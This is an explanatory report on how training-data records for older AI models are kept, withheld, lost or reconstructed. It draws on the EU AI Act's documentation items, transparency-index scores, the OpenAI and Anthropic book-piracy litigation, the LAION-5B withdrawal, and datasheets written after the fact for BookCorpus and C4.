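# Documenting the training data of AI models built before the rules

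## What a training record contains and what later rules ask for

A large language model is a program that learns from examples to predict text, and recent models need trillions of words. The developer gathers the text, discards most of it, and trains the model on the rest, slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) with each batch. After training, the model runs on its parameters alone, so using it doesn't require anyone to keep the text, the scripts that cleaned it, or a record of which examples were held out for testing.

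A training record is the files and documents that preserve those facts. The European Union's AI Act now requires many developers to document some of them. Many models still in use predate this requirement, and their developers kept whatever records suited them at the time. An *older model* is one released before the cut-off date of the relevant documentation rule.

In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) attribute thin dataset documentation to how researchers earn prestige. Researchers compete on algorithms and give little attention to the datasets used to compare those algorithms. Careful data work earns little credit, so few people do it or describe it.

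### From web crawl to release

Suppose a company builds a text model called Plover in 2021 and releases it a year later. The company and model are invented, but the steps are standard. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives real numbers for a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and code.

Plover's engineers first download web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of snapshots of the web. They also send out their own crawler for scientific papers and license a newspaper archive. Records from this step can include a source list, the date of each crawl, the newspaper contract and the crawler's settings. For Olmo 3, the source list covers 104 Common Crawl snapshots, ending on 31 December 2024, and 238 million PDFs. The institute's crawler fetched the PDFs under the name AI2Bot and obeyed robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers which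 pages not to visit.

Engineers remove duplicates next, because the same press release may appear on thousands of pages. They can easily remove exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of every document and keeping one document per fingerprint. For near-copies, they need a similarity measure and have to choose a threshold. Ettinger and colleagues began this step with 38.7 billion web documents. Exact matching cut them to 12.8 billion and near-matching to 9.8 billion, and a third pass deleted long repeated passages, which made up 14% of the remaining text. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, a detail that nobody could guess from the finished dataset.

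Filtering removes spam, adult content, pages in the wrong language and text that looks like junk. In Olmo 3, most filtering happened before deduplication and removed more documents than deduplication did, cutting the total from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion. The record of this step consists of the filter code, every threshold, and ideally the rejected documents or a sample of them, because nobody can tell from the remaining documents alone what the filter wrongly removed. Thresholds take little space to record. For example, those in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small models that run on a user's own device, include a score of at least 0.65 from a classifier that recognises English and a length of 50 to 100,000 words.

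Code and thresholds are not always enough to recover the same data. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used a classifier to give every web page a quality score *s* between 0 and 1. They kept a page only if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with its parameter set to 9 exceeded 1 − *s*. In the software they used, such a draw exceeds a value *x* with probability (1 + *x*)⁻⁹, so they kept a page with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. A page with a score of 1 was always kept, while a score of 0.5 gave it about one chance in 38 and a score of 0 gave it one in 512. Someone with the classifier, the formula and the raw crawl could therefore rebuild a collection with the same statistics but a different selection of pages, unless OpenAI also saved the random seed or a list of the pages it kept.

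Plover's engineers then decide how heavily training draws on each source of the remaining text. These mixing weights can make a source's share of the training mix very different from its share of the available text. The pool for Olmo 3 held 137 billion tokens of computer code (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the final mix held 409 billion, or about three passes over the same code. Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion.

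Before training starts, the team sets aside a validation set for tuning choices along the way and a test set that should stay untouched until the end. If one copy of a page lands in validation and another in training, the validation score partly measures memory, and Brown and colleagues give this as a reason for removing duplicates. Much of the final testing also relies on public benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers, and those questions may already be in the crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* describes looking for them by matching sequences of 13 consecutive words or tokens and deleting every document that shared one with a benchmark item, 2.3 million documents in all. This step can leave a list of the items in each set and the results of the overlap search.

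A log of the training run can record which documents the model processed, in what order and how often. The pool of available documents is a poor substitute for that log because a model may not train on all of them. GPT-3's training, for example, used only about 40% of its filtered web documents. The Olmo 3 team set out to release every data point, but it notes that its published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

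The last part of the record covers testing and release. Here, a note of which benchmarks the team used during development and which it held back matters more than the scores. The Olmo 3 developers held back four benchmarks and did not run the model on them before release.

Even together, these files don't record why decisions were made. Hutchinson and colleagues propose five documents for any dataset: a requirements specification, a design document, an implementation diary, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The diary is the one nobody can regenerate from surviving code, because it explains each decision and records the surprises along the way. A datasheet, a structured set of questions and answers about how a dataset was made and what it contains, includes some of the same information in a single document.

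### Provenance, curation and split

*Provenance* means where training data came from, who held it, and how and when the developer obtained it. *Curation* means the choices made in filtering, removing duplicates, labelling and mixing to turn raw data into training data. The *split* is the division of data into parts for training, tuning choices (validation) and the final test.

A developer can know or publish one of these without the others. Documentation that consists only of the words "trained on Common Crawl" gives some of the provenance but none of the curation. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares several public datasets drawn from this archive. The Pile's makers took a single snapshot and dropped pages unlike those in a reference collection. RefinedWeb's makers applied hand-written rules and removed both exact and near duplicates. RedPajama v2 has 84 unfiltered snapshots, with labels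 that let users do the filtering. Two models documented as trained on Common Crawl could therefore have little training text in common.

GPT-3's book data has the opposite problem, with detailed records of its curation but almost none of its provenance. Brown and colleagues give the size of a collection called Books2 (55 billion tokens), its weight in the training mix (8%) and the share of it that training covered (43%), but they say only that the collection is "internet-based" when describing where the books came from.

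The split can fail even when the other two are in fairly good order. The same team tried to delete benchmark text from GPT-3's training data, but a bug made the filter miss long documents such as books. The team discovered this after training and could not afford to retrain. The public knows that the actual split differed from the intended one because the team checked and reported it. GPT-4 shows the reverse pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes contamination figures for each exam and benchmark but leaves the training dataset almost undescribed.

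Three kinds of auditor want different parts of the record. An auditor checking for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, could search the training text instead of guessing from suspiciously high scores. An auditor checking for bias could see whose writing the sources and filters left out and what practices produced the data. Those practices matter in cases like the predictive-policing models that Hutchinson and colleagues cite, where the source data reflected racially discriminatory and corrupt police work. An auditor looking for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, could trace who had the chance to plant examples and inspect what they supplied.

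### The data items in EU law

The AI Act requires technical documentation from providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at 10²³ floating-point operations of training computation for models that can generate text, speech, images or video, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so an older model of its size exceeds the computation threshold. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses systemic risk. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

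*Annex XI* to the Act lists what the documentation must contain. The items on data cover training, testing and validation data "where applicable", and the whole list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The amendments of July 2026 did not change these items. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns each item into an entry on a *Model Documentation Form*, with suggested lengths for the answers and a note of who may see them.

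| Data item in Annex XI | Entry on the form | Open to companies building on the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type and provenance | Tick boxes: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data, other | Yes |
| Curation methods | General description, about 300 words | Yes |
| Number of data points | Separate sizes for training, testing and validation data | No |
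| Scope and main characteristics | Domain, geography, language and so on, about 200 words | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | About 300 words, including how it got the rights to third-party data | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | About 400 words, covering illegal content and unlawful use of personal data | No |
| Methods to detect identifiable biases | About 200 words | No |

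Companies that build on a model get less documentation because the Act sets a shorter list for them, which the European Commission's *Annex 12* page reproduces. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can see every item, but only on request. National authorities go through the AI Office and get less precise figures. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The public sees none of this documentation but gets a separate summary, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a list of data sources with some information on processing.

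The Open Data Institute objects to the form's open text boxes. It argues in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that asking for a "general description" invites sparse answers, and it proposes specific criteria and pre-defined categories instead. The objection seems right, at least for curation. A developer could describe its filtering honestly in three hundred words without naming a threshold, whereas the Olmo 3 team needed several pages for its web data alone.

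The gap between the list and what an audit needs is larger. Annex XI requires a description of the data but does not mention filter code, rejected documents, mixing weights or the list of items in each part of the split. The form records only the sizes of the split's three parts. A provider could truthfully fill in every row of the table and still have nothing that an auditor could search for a test question. This helps developers of older models, because people who remember the work can write a description after the files are gone.

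OpenAI's disclosure on the same items got worse between 2020 and 2023. The GPT-3 paper covers much of the list. It names five sources with their sizes and weights, dates the web crawls to 2016–2019, and describes the filter and the deduplication method. It is weaker on the origin of the books and on the last row of the table. Brown and colleagues did study bias, but they tested the finished model's output rather than checking the data. They found, for instance, that for 83% of 388 occupations the model was more likely to produce a male word than a female one.

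The GPT-4 report has one sentence on where the pretraining data came from: publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI withheld further details of how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. For later models, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds the documentation scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

OpenAI must have had at least some record of GPT-4's training data in March 2023. While checking the model for contamination, OpenAI's staff found that parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench had accidentally been included in the training set, and they dropped that benchmark from the reported results. They could hardly have found this without a searchable copy of the training data.

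## Records that are withheld, lost or were never made

OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data private. Outsiders would know just as little about the data if OpenAI had erased it or had never recorded what it used, but these situations need different responses.

A withheld record exists, but the developer keeps it private, and a court or regulator can compel the developer to hand it over. A lost record once existed but was destroyed or decayed. No order can recover it, so investigators have to reconstruct what they can from backups, other people's copies, surviving code and witnesses. Some records were never made. If nobody noted why a filter discarded every page under 50 words, and the engineer has forgotten, there is nothing to hand over or reconstruct. An auditor can then only test the finished model to see whether the choice did any harm.

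The labels "withheld", "lost" and "never made" fit individual records better than whole models. For GPT-3, OpenAI published the size of the Books2 collection but withheld its contents, and later deleted the collection. It may never have saved the list of web pages that passed the random draw in its quality filter. If a dataset survives, researchers can still write a missing description years later, as they did for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books.

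Outsiders usually can't tell whether records were withheld, lost or never made. It therefore makes sense to start with legal compulsion, which would at least require the developer to state what records it still has. Starting with tests of the model would mean relying on weaker evidence when the records might still exist.

### What companies keep private

The best evidence on withholding comes from an annual index of how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, each worth one point. Seven companies reported on their own flagship model as of May 2025. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge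 their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Twelve of the questions cover data acquisition, including the five largest sources of licensed data and the name of the company's web crawler. Another five cover the data's properties: its size, languages, subject matter, whether any third party has access to it, and whether it is described in enough detail for someone else to replicate it.

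| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
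| Midjourney, V7 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Data properties was the lowest-scoring area. On a separate question, no developer, not even IBM, got the point for measuring and disclosing the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

IBM's perfect marks on data suggest that companies don't have to stay silent, and Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation results from each company's choices. One company declined to take part, saying that this sort of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers overall (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses.

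The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues made many questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. Still, some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs published its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out.

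A zero in the table doesn't prove that the company has a record to withhold, because the index measures only what companies disclose. There is other evidence about OpenAI. In a court order of November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wrote that two book datasets were the only training datasets OpenAI said it had ever deleted, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. If OpenAI was right, it still had the training data for o3 but disclosed none of the data's properties.

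### Books1 and Books2

The two deleted datasets were Books1 and Books2. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the authors' copyright suits against OpenAI, which Judge Sidney Stein is hearing in New York. According to Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018 from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI made the datasets from these books and trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, more than a year before the Authors Guild sued.

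In Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI itself called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2", and changed the names in the GPT-3 paper to conceal the source. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges training both models on LibGen books. It denies using LibGen downloads for any other model in the case, which also covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

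The number of books is blacked out in the public copy of the authors' brief. Press coverage put it at more than 100,000, which may be far too low. If an average book has 100,000 words, or roughly 130,000 tokens, the 55 billion tokens in Books2 alone would equal over 400,000 books.

OpenAI's account of why it deleted the datasets has changed. In March 2024 its outside lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025 Michael Trinh, a lawyer at the company, testified on its behalf that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's lawyers then told Trinh not to answer further questions, citing attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. That June the company withdrew the 2024 letter and replaced it with a version that left out the reference to non-use. By late July it maintained that all its reasons for the deletion were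 privileged, and the full reason is still not public.

The plaintiffs sought OpenAI's internal messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* describes an early order for the company to turn over most of its employees' communications on the subject. On 24 November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce its lawyers' communications from 2022 about the deletion and about LibGen. The order also required OpenAI's in-house lawyers to give depositions, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Wang, who considered the messages "likely probative of willfulness". A finding of wilful infringement raises the maximum damages to $150,000 per work.

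Stein set aside the November order on 6 February 2026, so the lawyers' messages stay private. Wang had held that OpenAI gave up its privilege in three ways: by disclosing non-use as a reason, by repeatedly changing its position, and by denying that it had infringed wilfully. Stein rejected all three, finding that the remark about non-use revealed no legal advice and that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers, even if it had sometimes put this badly. Stein also found that a company can deny wilfulness without claiming to have acted in good faith, a defence that OpenAI had told the court it wouldn't use. Stein agreed with Wang that the plaintiffs had not shown that the messages served a crime or fraud.

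OpenAI had more success reconstructing the datasets. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI copyright cases, quotes the same March 2024 letter at length. In it, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that they were looking for surviving copies and, in case none turned up, gathering information about what the datasets contained. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the plaintiffs, who contend that they are incomplete. The published token count allows a rough check, because the recovered Books2 is incomplete if it falls far short of that count after the same processing.

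In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that Stein had allowed 56 outside briefs by early November. The parties finished their own briefs later that month, and the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) lists a hearing as the next step. The lawsuit has given the plaintiffs, but not the public, access to at least part of a lost record.

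### LAION-5B and links that go dead

LAION-5B is harder to classify because it contains links to images, not the images themselves. LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset in 2022 with about 5.85 billion links, each paired with the text that accompanied the image. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on parts of the dataset.

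In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel picked out candidates using the "unsafe" scores that LAION supplied with the links, then checked them against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel warned that this was probably a large undercount, partly because many images were no longer online. LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from its partners, including child-protection organisations.

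LAION was right to withdraw the original LAION-5B, since a public copy would help people find abuse images. But the withdrawal didn't change the models developers had already trained, and it made them harder to audit. An auditor who finds a link in Re-LAION-5B can be fairly confident that it was in the original too. The auditor can conclude much less from a link's absence, because the new list has about 5.5 billion entries, some 300 million fewer than the old one, and the 2,236 flagged links explain almost none of that difference. The cleaned list is least useful for finding out whether a particular model trained on abuse images, because LAION removed the links an auditor would need. An organisation with legal authority to hold the original would have to run that search.

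Even with a complete copy of the original list of links, an auditor may be unable to see some of the training data. A link that led to a photograph of a bicycle in 2022 may now lead to an advertisement or to nothing, so the auditor knows where the picture came from but can't see it. A web archive may have a copy. If the developer saved a fingerprint of each file when downloading it, the auditor can check whether the picture now at the link is the same one. If the developer kept the downloaded files, the record is withheld rather than lost. The auditor should therefore ask the developer for its copies before searching the archives, and rely on tests of the model only for whatever is still missing.

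Records that somebody else holds cause similar confusion. A developer that bought a dataset may truthfully say it has no record of how the seller collected the data, even though the seller has a complete one. Wan and colleagues gave a company credit if it disclosed that it lacked a piece of information and named whoever it relied on to have it. This rule is sensible because a regulator then knows where to send the next request.

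### Why developers hide, delete or never write records

OpenAI gave competition as one of its reasons for not describing GPT-4's training data. This is a plausible reason to withhold filters and mixing weights, which can take many experiments to find but very little effort to copy. It is a much less plausible reason to withhold the languages in the data or its rough size.

Copyright also gives developers a reason not to disclose their sources. Wan and colleagues think pending lawsuits discourage disclosure, which is plausible given the sums involved. At $150,000 per work, infringing the copyright of 100,000 books would cost up to $15 billion.

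A lawsuit can also be a reason to delete files. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* describes how Judge William Alsup ruled against the company on the pirated copies, noting that it expected to keep them forever. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. According to the National Law Review, the settlement requires it to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and a second pirate library, along with any copies made from them, subject to certain duties to preserve evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment. Anthropic has stated that none of its commercially released language models were trained on these datasets, which will be much harder for anyone else to check once the files are gone.

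Wang treated the messages about OpenAI's deletion as possible evidence of wilful infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World contrasted this with Alsup's ruling and concluded: "Damned if you do, damned if you don't." Stein's later decision makes it harder for plaintiffs to learn why a company deleted its data, at least when lawyers advised on the deletion. Developers therefore probably have more reason to delete pirated books than to keep them. They could delete the text and still preserve much of the record by keeping a list of titles, the file fingerprints and the token counts.

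Privacy law also gives developers a reason to delete training data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form no longer than they need it, and a web crawl is full of names, addresses and personal stories. A developer that has finished training may struggle to justify keeping all of it. The rule is a weak reason for not having filter code or mixing weights, which contain little or no personal data.

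Many records were never made because nobody expected to need them. Hutchinson and colleagues observed in 2021 that machine-learning researchers didn't follow the routine practice of logging changes to their datasets through version control, or deposit the datasets in institutional repositories. They also argue that the low prestige of data work leads to poor documentation, which makes researchers value datasets even less.

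Where no records were made, the only source is the people who did the work, and they change jobs. Trinh, who testified for OpenAI about the 2022 deletion, joined the company in September 2023. According to the authors' brief, Benjamin Mann was one of the employees who downloaded LibGen books for OpenAI. According to the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he was downloading millions of books from the same site for Anthropic by June 2021. OpenAI still had Books1 and Books2 then, but one of the people best placed to explain them was working for a competitor.

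## Datasheets and how they are written after the fact

Someone who never worked on a dataset can still document much of it from a surviving copy after its builders have left. The usual template is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

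"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends that creators read the questions before collecting any data and answer them during the work, because a difficult question might still change a decision. A datasheet written now for a model trained five years ago comes too late to change those decisions, but users and auditors can still learn from it what the data contains and how the developer produced it.

### The seven groups of questions

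The final version of *Datasheets for Datasets*, from 2021, has 57 questions in seven groups. Each group ends with "Any other comments?", so 50 of the questions are substantive.

| Group | What it asks | Likeliest source of an answer years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation (3) | Why the dataset exists, who made it, who paid | Papers and grant records; people, for the reasons |
| Composition (15) | What the items are, how many there are, and which are missing, duplicated or sensitive | The data itself |
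| Collection (11) | How, when and by whom; whether the people in the data knew and agreed | Crawler code, logs and contracts; otherwise people |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling (3) | What the creators did to the raw data, and whether the raw data and software survive | Code |
| Uses (5) | What people have done with the dataset and what they should avoid | Published papers and the writer's judgement |
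| Distribution (6) | Who can get it, how, and on what terms | Release pages and licences |
| Maintenance (7) | Who hosts, corrects and updates it | Whoever is responsible now |

Anyone with a copy of the data can answer most of the composition questions. Counting documents, finding duplicates and searching for email addresses takes computing time but no inside knowledge, and two people who run the same script should get the same result.

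Code and logs matter more for collection and preprocessing, but a project may have several versions of a filter script and no record of which one produced the final dataset. A script that split the data at random won't reproduce the split unless someone saved the random seed.

Only the people who built a dataset can explain why they chose a threshold or what they tried first, unless they wrote it down at the time. The same is often true of who labelled the data and what they were paid. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), which adapts the datasheet for machine translation, has an outside expert fill in the answers. It warns that the expert will rarely know much about collection or preprocessing, and it drops most of the questions on distribution.

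Gebru and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. The example datasheet in their final version covers a collection of film reviews that other researchers had made, and they marked some of the answers as unknown to them. They recommend answering as many questions as possible instead of giving up on the datasheet.

### Model cards and machine-readable formats

A datasheet describes a dataset, whereas a model card describes a trained model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual sections of a card: training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. A card may name the training data in a line or two, but it seldom has room to explain how the developer collected and filtered it.

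Datasheets and model cards are written for people, while Croissant, a format published by the industry consortium MLCommons, is meant to be read by software. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and fields in a standard structure, so a program can load the data without a person first working out the layout. The format is useful for finding and opening a dataset, but a valid file doesn't have to explain why the creators left anything out.

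In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose software that generates a *Data Provenance Card*, a structured list of the sources, licences, languages and tasks in a collection of datasets. They argue that when a model trains on many datasets, their separate documentation is hard to combine into something readers can navigate. Developers can search these cards and append one to another, whereas datasheets are meant to be read one at a time.

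Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering by hand makes creators think about their choices. Their argument is much weaker once nobody can change those choices. For an older model, a script is the best way to answer any question that can be answered by counting, and it leaves more time to find the people who can answer the rest.

### What documentation leaves out

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked 100 popular datasets, 25 each from the download sites Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. The paper first appeared in the proceedings of a 2023 conference, so it describes practices from before 2025. The researchers read only the page where users download the data and marked each piece of information as present or absent. The sections on collection and processing were the least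 complete.

| Information | Share of datasets that give it |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| What the items are | 92% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| Recommended splits | 31% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Who collected it and what they earned | 8% |
| A list of corrections | 0% |

These scores don't measure accuracy, and some of the missing details may be in a paper elsewhere. On Hugging Face, 92% of the datasets came with recommended splits, compared with 8% to 12% on the other three sites. Rondina and colleagues think much of this kind of variation comes from the sites' own forms, since people tend to fill in the fields they are shown.

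Model cards have a similar gap. Liang and colleagues looked at 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About three-quarters of the cards had a training section, making it the most common section the researchers measured. But only a third of these training sections discussed the training data, and many gave technical settings instead. Multiplying these shares gives about one model in ten with a training section that described its data. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that "Training Data" was among the headings that developers most often left empty.

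Disclosure has since become rarer among the models people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data received 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Warnings may have improved. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 popular cards had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, though the sample is small.

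A Hugging Face employee on Liang's team wrote basic cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. That's probably enough time to organize information that is already public, but not to investigate a dataset whose makers left almost no description.

### BookCorpus

Researchers call the backlog of missing descriptions *documentation debt*, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they put speed before quality. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others, who applied it to training sets that nobody had documented and that were too large to document afterwards. The 2022 paper attributes the debt both to information that is missing and to information that exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. As an example of the second,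 researchers kept using the sex column of the German Credit dataset after a published report had found it unreliable.

Some undocumented datasets are small enough to document later. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a full datasheet for BookCorpus, a dataset used in training more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT. Its makers, at the University of Toronto and MIT, had published a short paragraph about it and six summary statistics, reporting 11,038 free books from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks.

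By 2021 the makers of BookCorpus had stopped distributing it and were telling visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent found the old files still on the makers' website and downloaded them through a security flaw, which they reported. For comparison, they obtained a 2020 replica called BookCorpusOpen and collected the catalogue entries for 411,826 books on Smashwords.

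Bandy and Vincent first checked that they had the right files. BookCorpus came in two forms, one with a text file per book and one with all the sentences in two large files. The large files contained 74,004,228 sentences and 984,846,357 words, which matched the published figures exactly. The separate book files fell more than 170 million words short. Ninety-eight were empty, and 655 were below the 20,000-word minimum that the makers said they had applied, which probably means that many were cut off. Bandy and Vincent couldn't fully explain the shortfall.

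File names suggested that 2,930 books appeared more than once. A program that compares files confirmed identical copies for all but five, and the researchers inspected those by hand. BookCorpus turned out to contain only 7,185 different books:

| Copies of each book | Number of books | Files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,255 | 4,255 |
| 2 | 2,101 | 4,202 |
| 3 | 741 | 2,223 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
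| Total | 7,185 | 11,038 |

The makers had sorted the files into genre folders, and the duplicates probably arose because Smashwords lists some books under several genres. A developer who trained on every file would have unintentionally given six books five times the weight of most others.

Bandy and Vincent studied licences by searching the books for copyright notices. One sentence forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times, and a similar one, which began with a statement that the book was free, appeared 109 times. They concluded that BookCorpus probably violated the copyright restrictions on many of its books. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current catalogue entries and found that 406 were no longer free.

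Romance made up 26% of the files in BookCorpus, compared with 18% of BookCorpusOpen and 16% of the Smashwords catalogue. The comparison is rough, because the BookCorpus figure counts duplicates and the catalogue is seven years newer. But the imbalance is large enough to matter to someone auditing a model for gender stereotypes.

Bandy and Vincent wrote "Unknown" for when the makers collected the books, who did the work and how they were paid, and whether anyone saved the raw files. They answered "Likely yes" on cleaning, because some books lacked their front matter and contractions such as "don't" had been split in two. They answered "Likely no" on ethical review, because the original paper doesn't mention one. Both answers use the word "likely", but the evidence for cleaning is stronger because it comes from the books' text rather than from an omission in the paper.

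The BookCorpus datasheet contains a typing error in its estimate of how many authors BookCorpus includes. The estimate multiplies the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords by the number of books in BookCorpus, which gives about 3,490 authors. But the calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the correct result is about 3,210. Anyone can find and fix the error because the datasheet shows the calculation.

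They also couldn't prove that Google or anyone else had trained on these exact files. Dataset names are little help in identifying which files were used. According to Bandy and Vincent, people have called BookCorpusOpen "Books1", which is also OpenAI's name for the dataset it made from LibGen downloads.

### What a filter removed from C4

Nobody could rerun the original collection of BookCorpus, because its software was no longer available. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, could be recreated, because the Google researchers who made it from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019 had published their scripts. Running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put copies of the results online.

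They released three versions. The first contains all the pages identified as English, the second was filtered with everything except a blocklist of "bad" words, and the third is the finished C4. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the blocklist, which discarded any page containing a listed word. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive words.

The blocklist cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The discarded documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. One likely reason is that a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. A datasheet that reported only the number of documents would understate how much text the filter removed.

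Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 discarded documents and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The blocklist was more likely to discard pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. In a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore material the blocklist was meant to catch, but the blocklist also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

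The blocklist also affected dialects of English unequally. It removed 42% of the documents that an automatic classifier labeled as African American English and 32% of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labeled as White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets and may make more mistakes on web pages, so the exact figures are doubtful, but only a large error could produce a gap that wide.

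No one could have learned this from the finished C4 alone, so Dodge and colleagues recommend that creators document what they excluded as well as the text's sources and contents. For an older model, documenting the exclusions depends on the developer still having the filter code and either the raw data or a way to download it again.

### Tracing licences back to their source

Mahari and colleagues, who work with lawyers, studied a narrower question across many more datasets, tracing the licences of 1,858 used for finetuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For each dataset, they gathered every licence reported in papers and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had attached to the data itself, and recorded its type and whether it allowed commercial use, required credit or imposed the same terms on copies.

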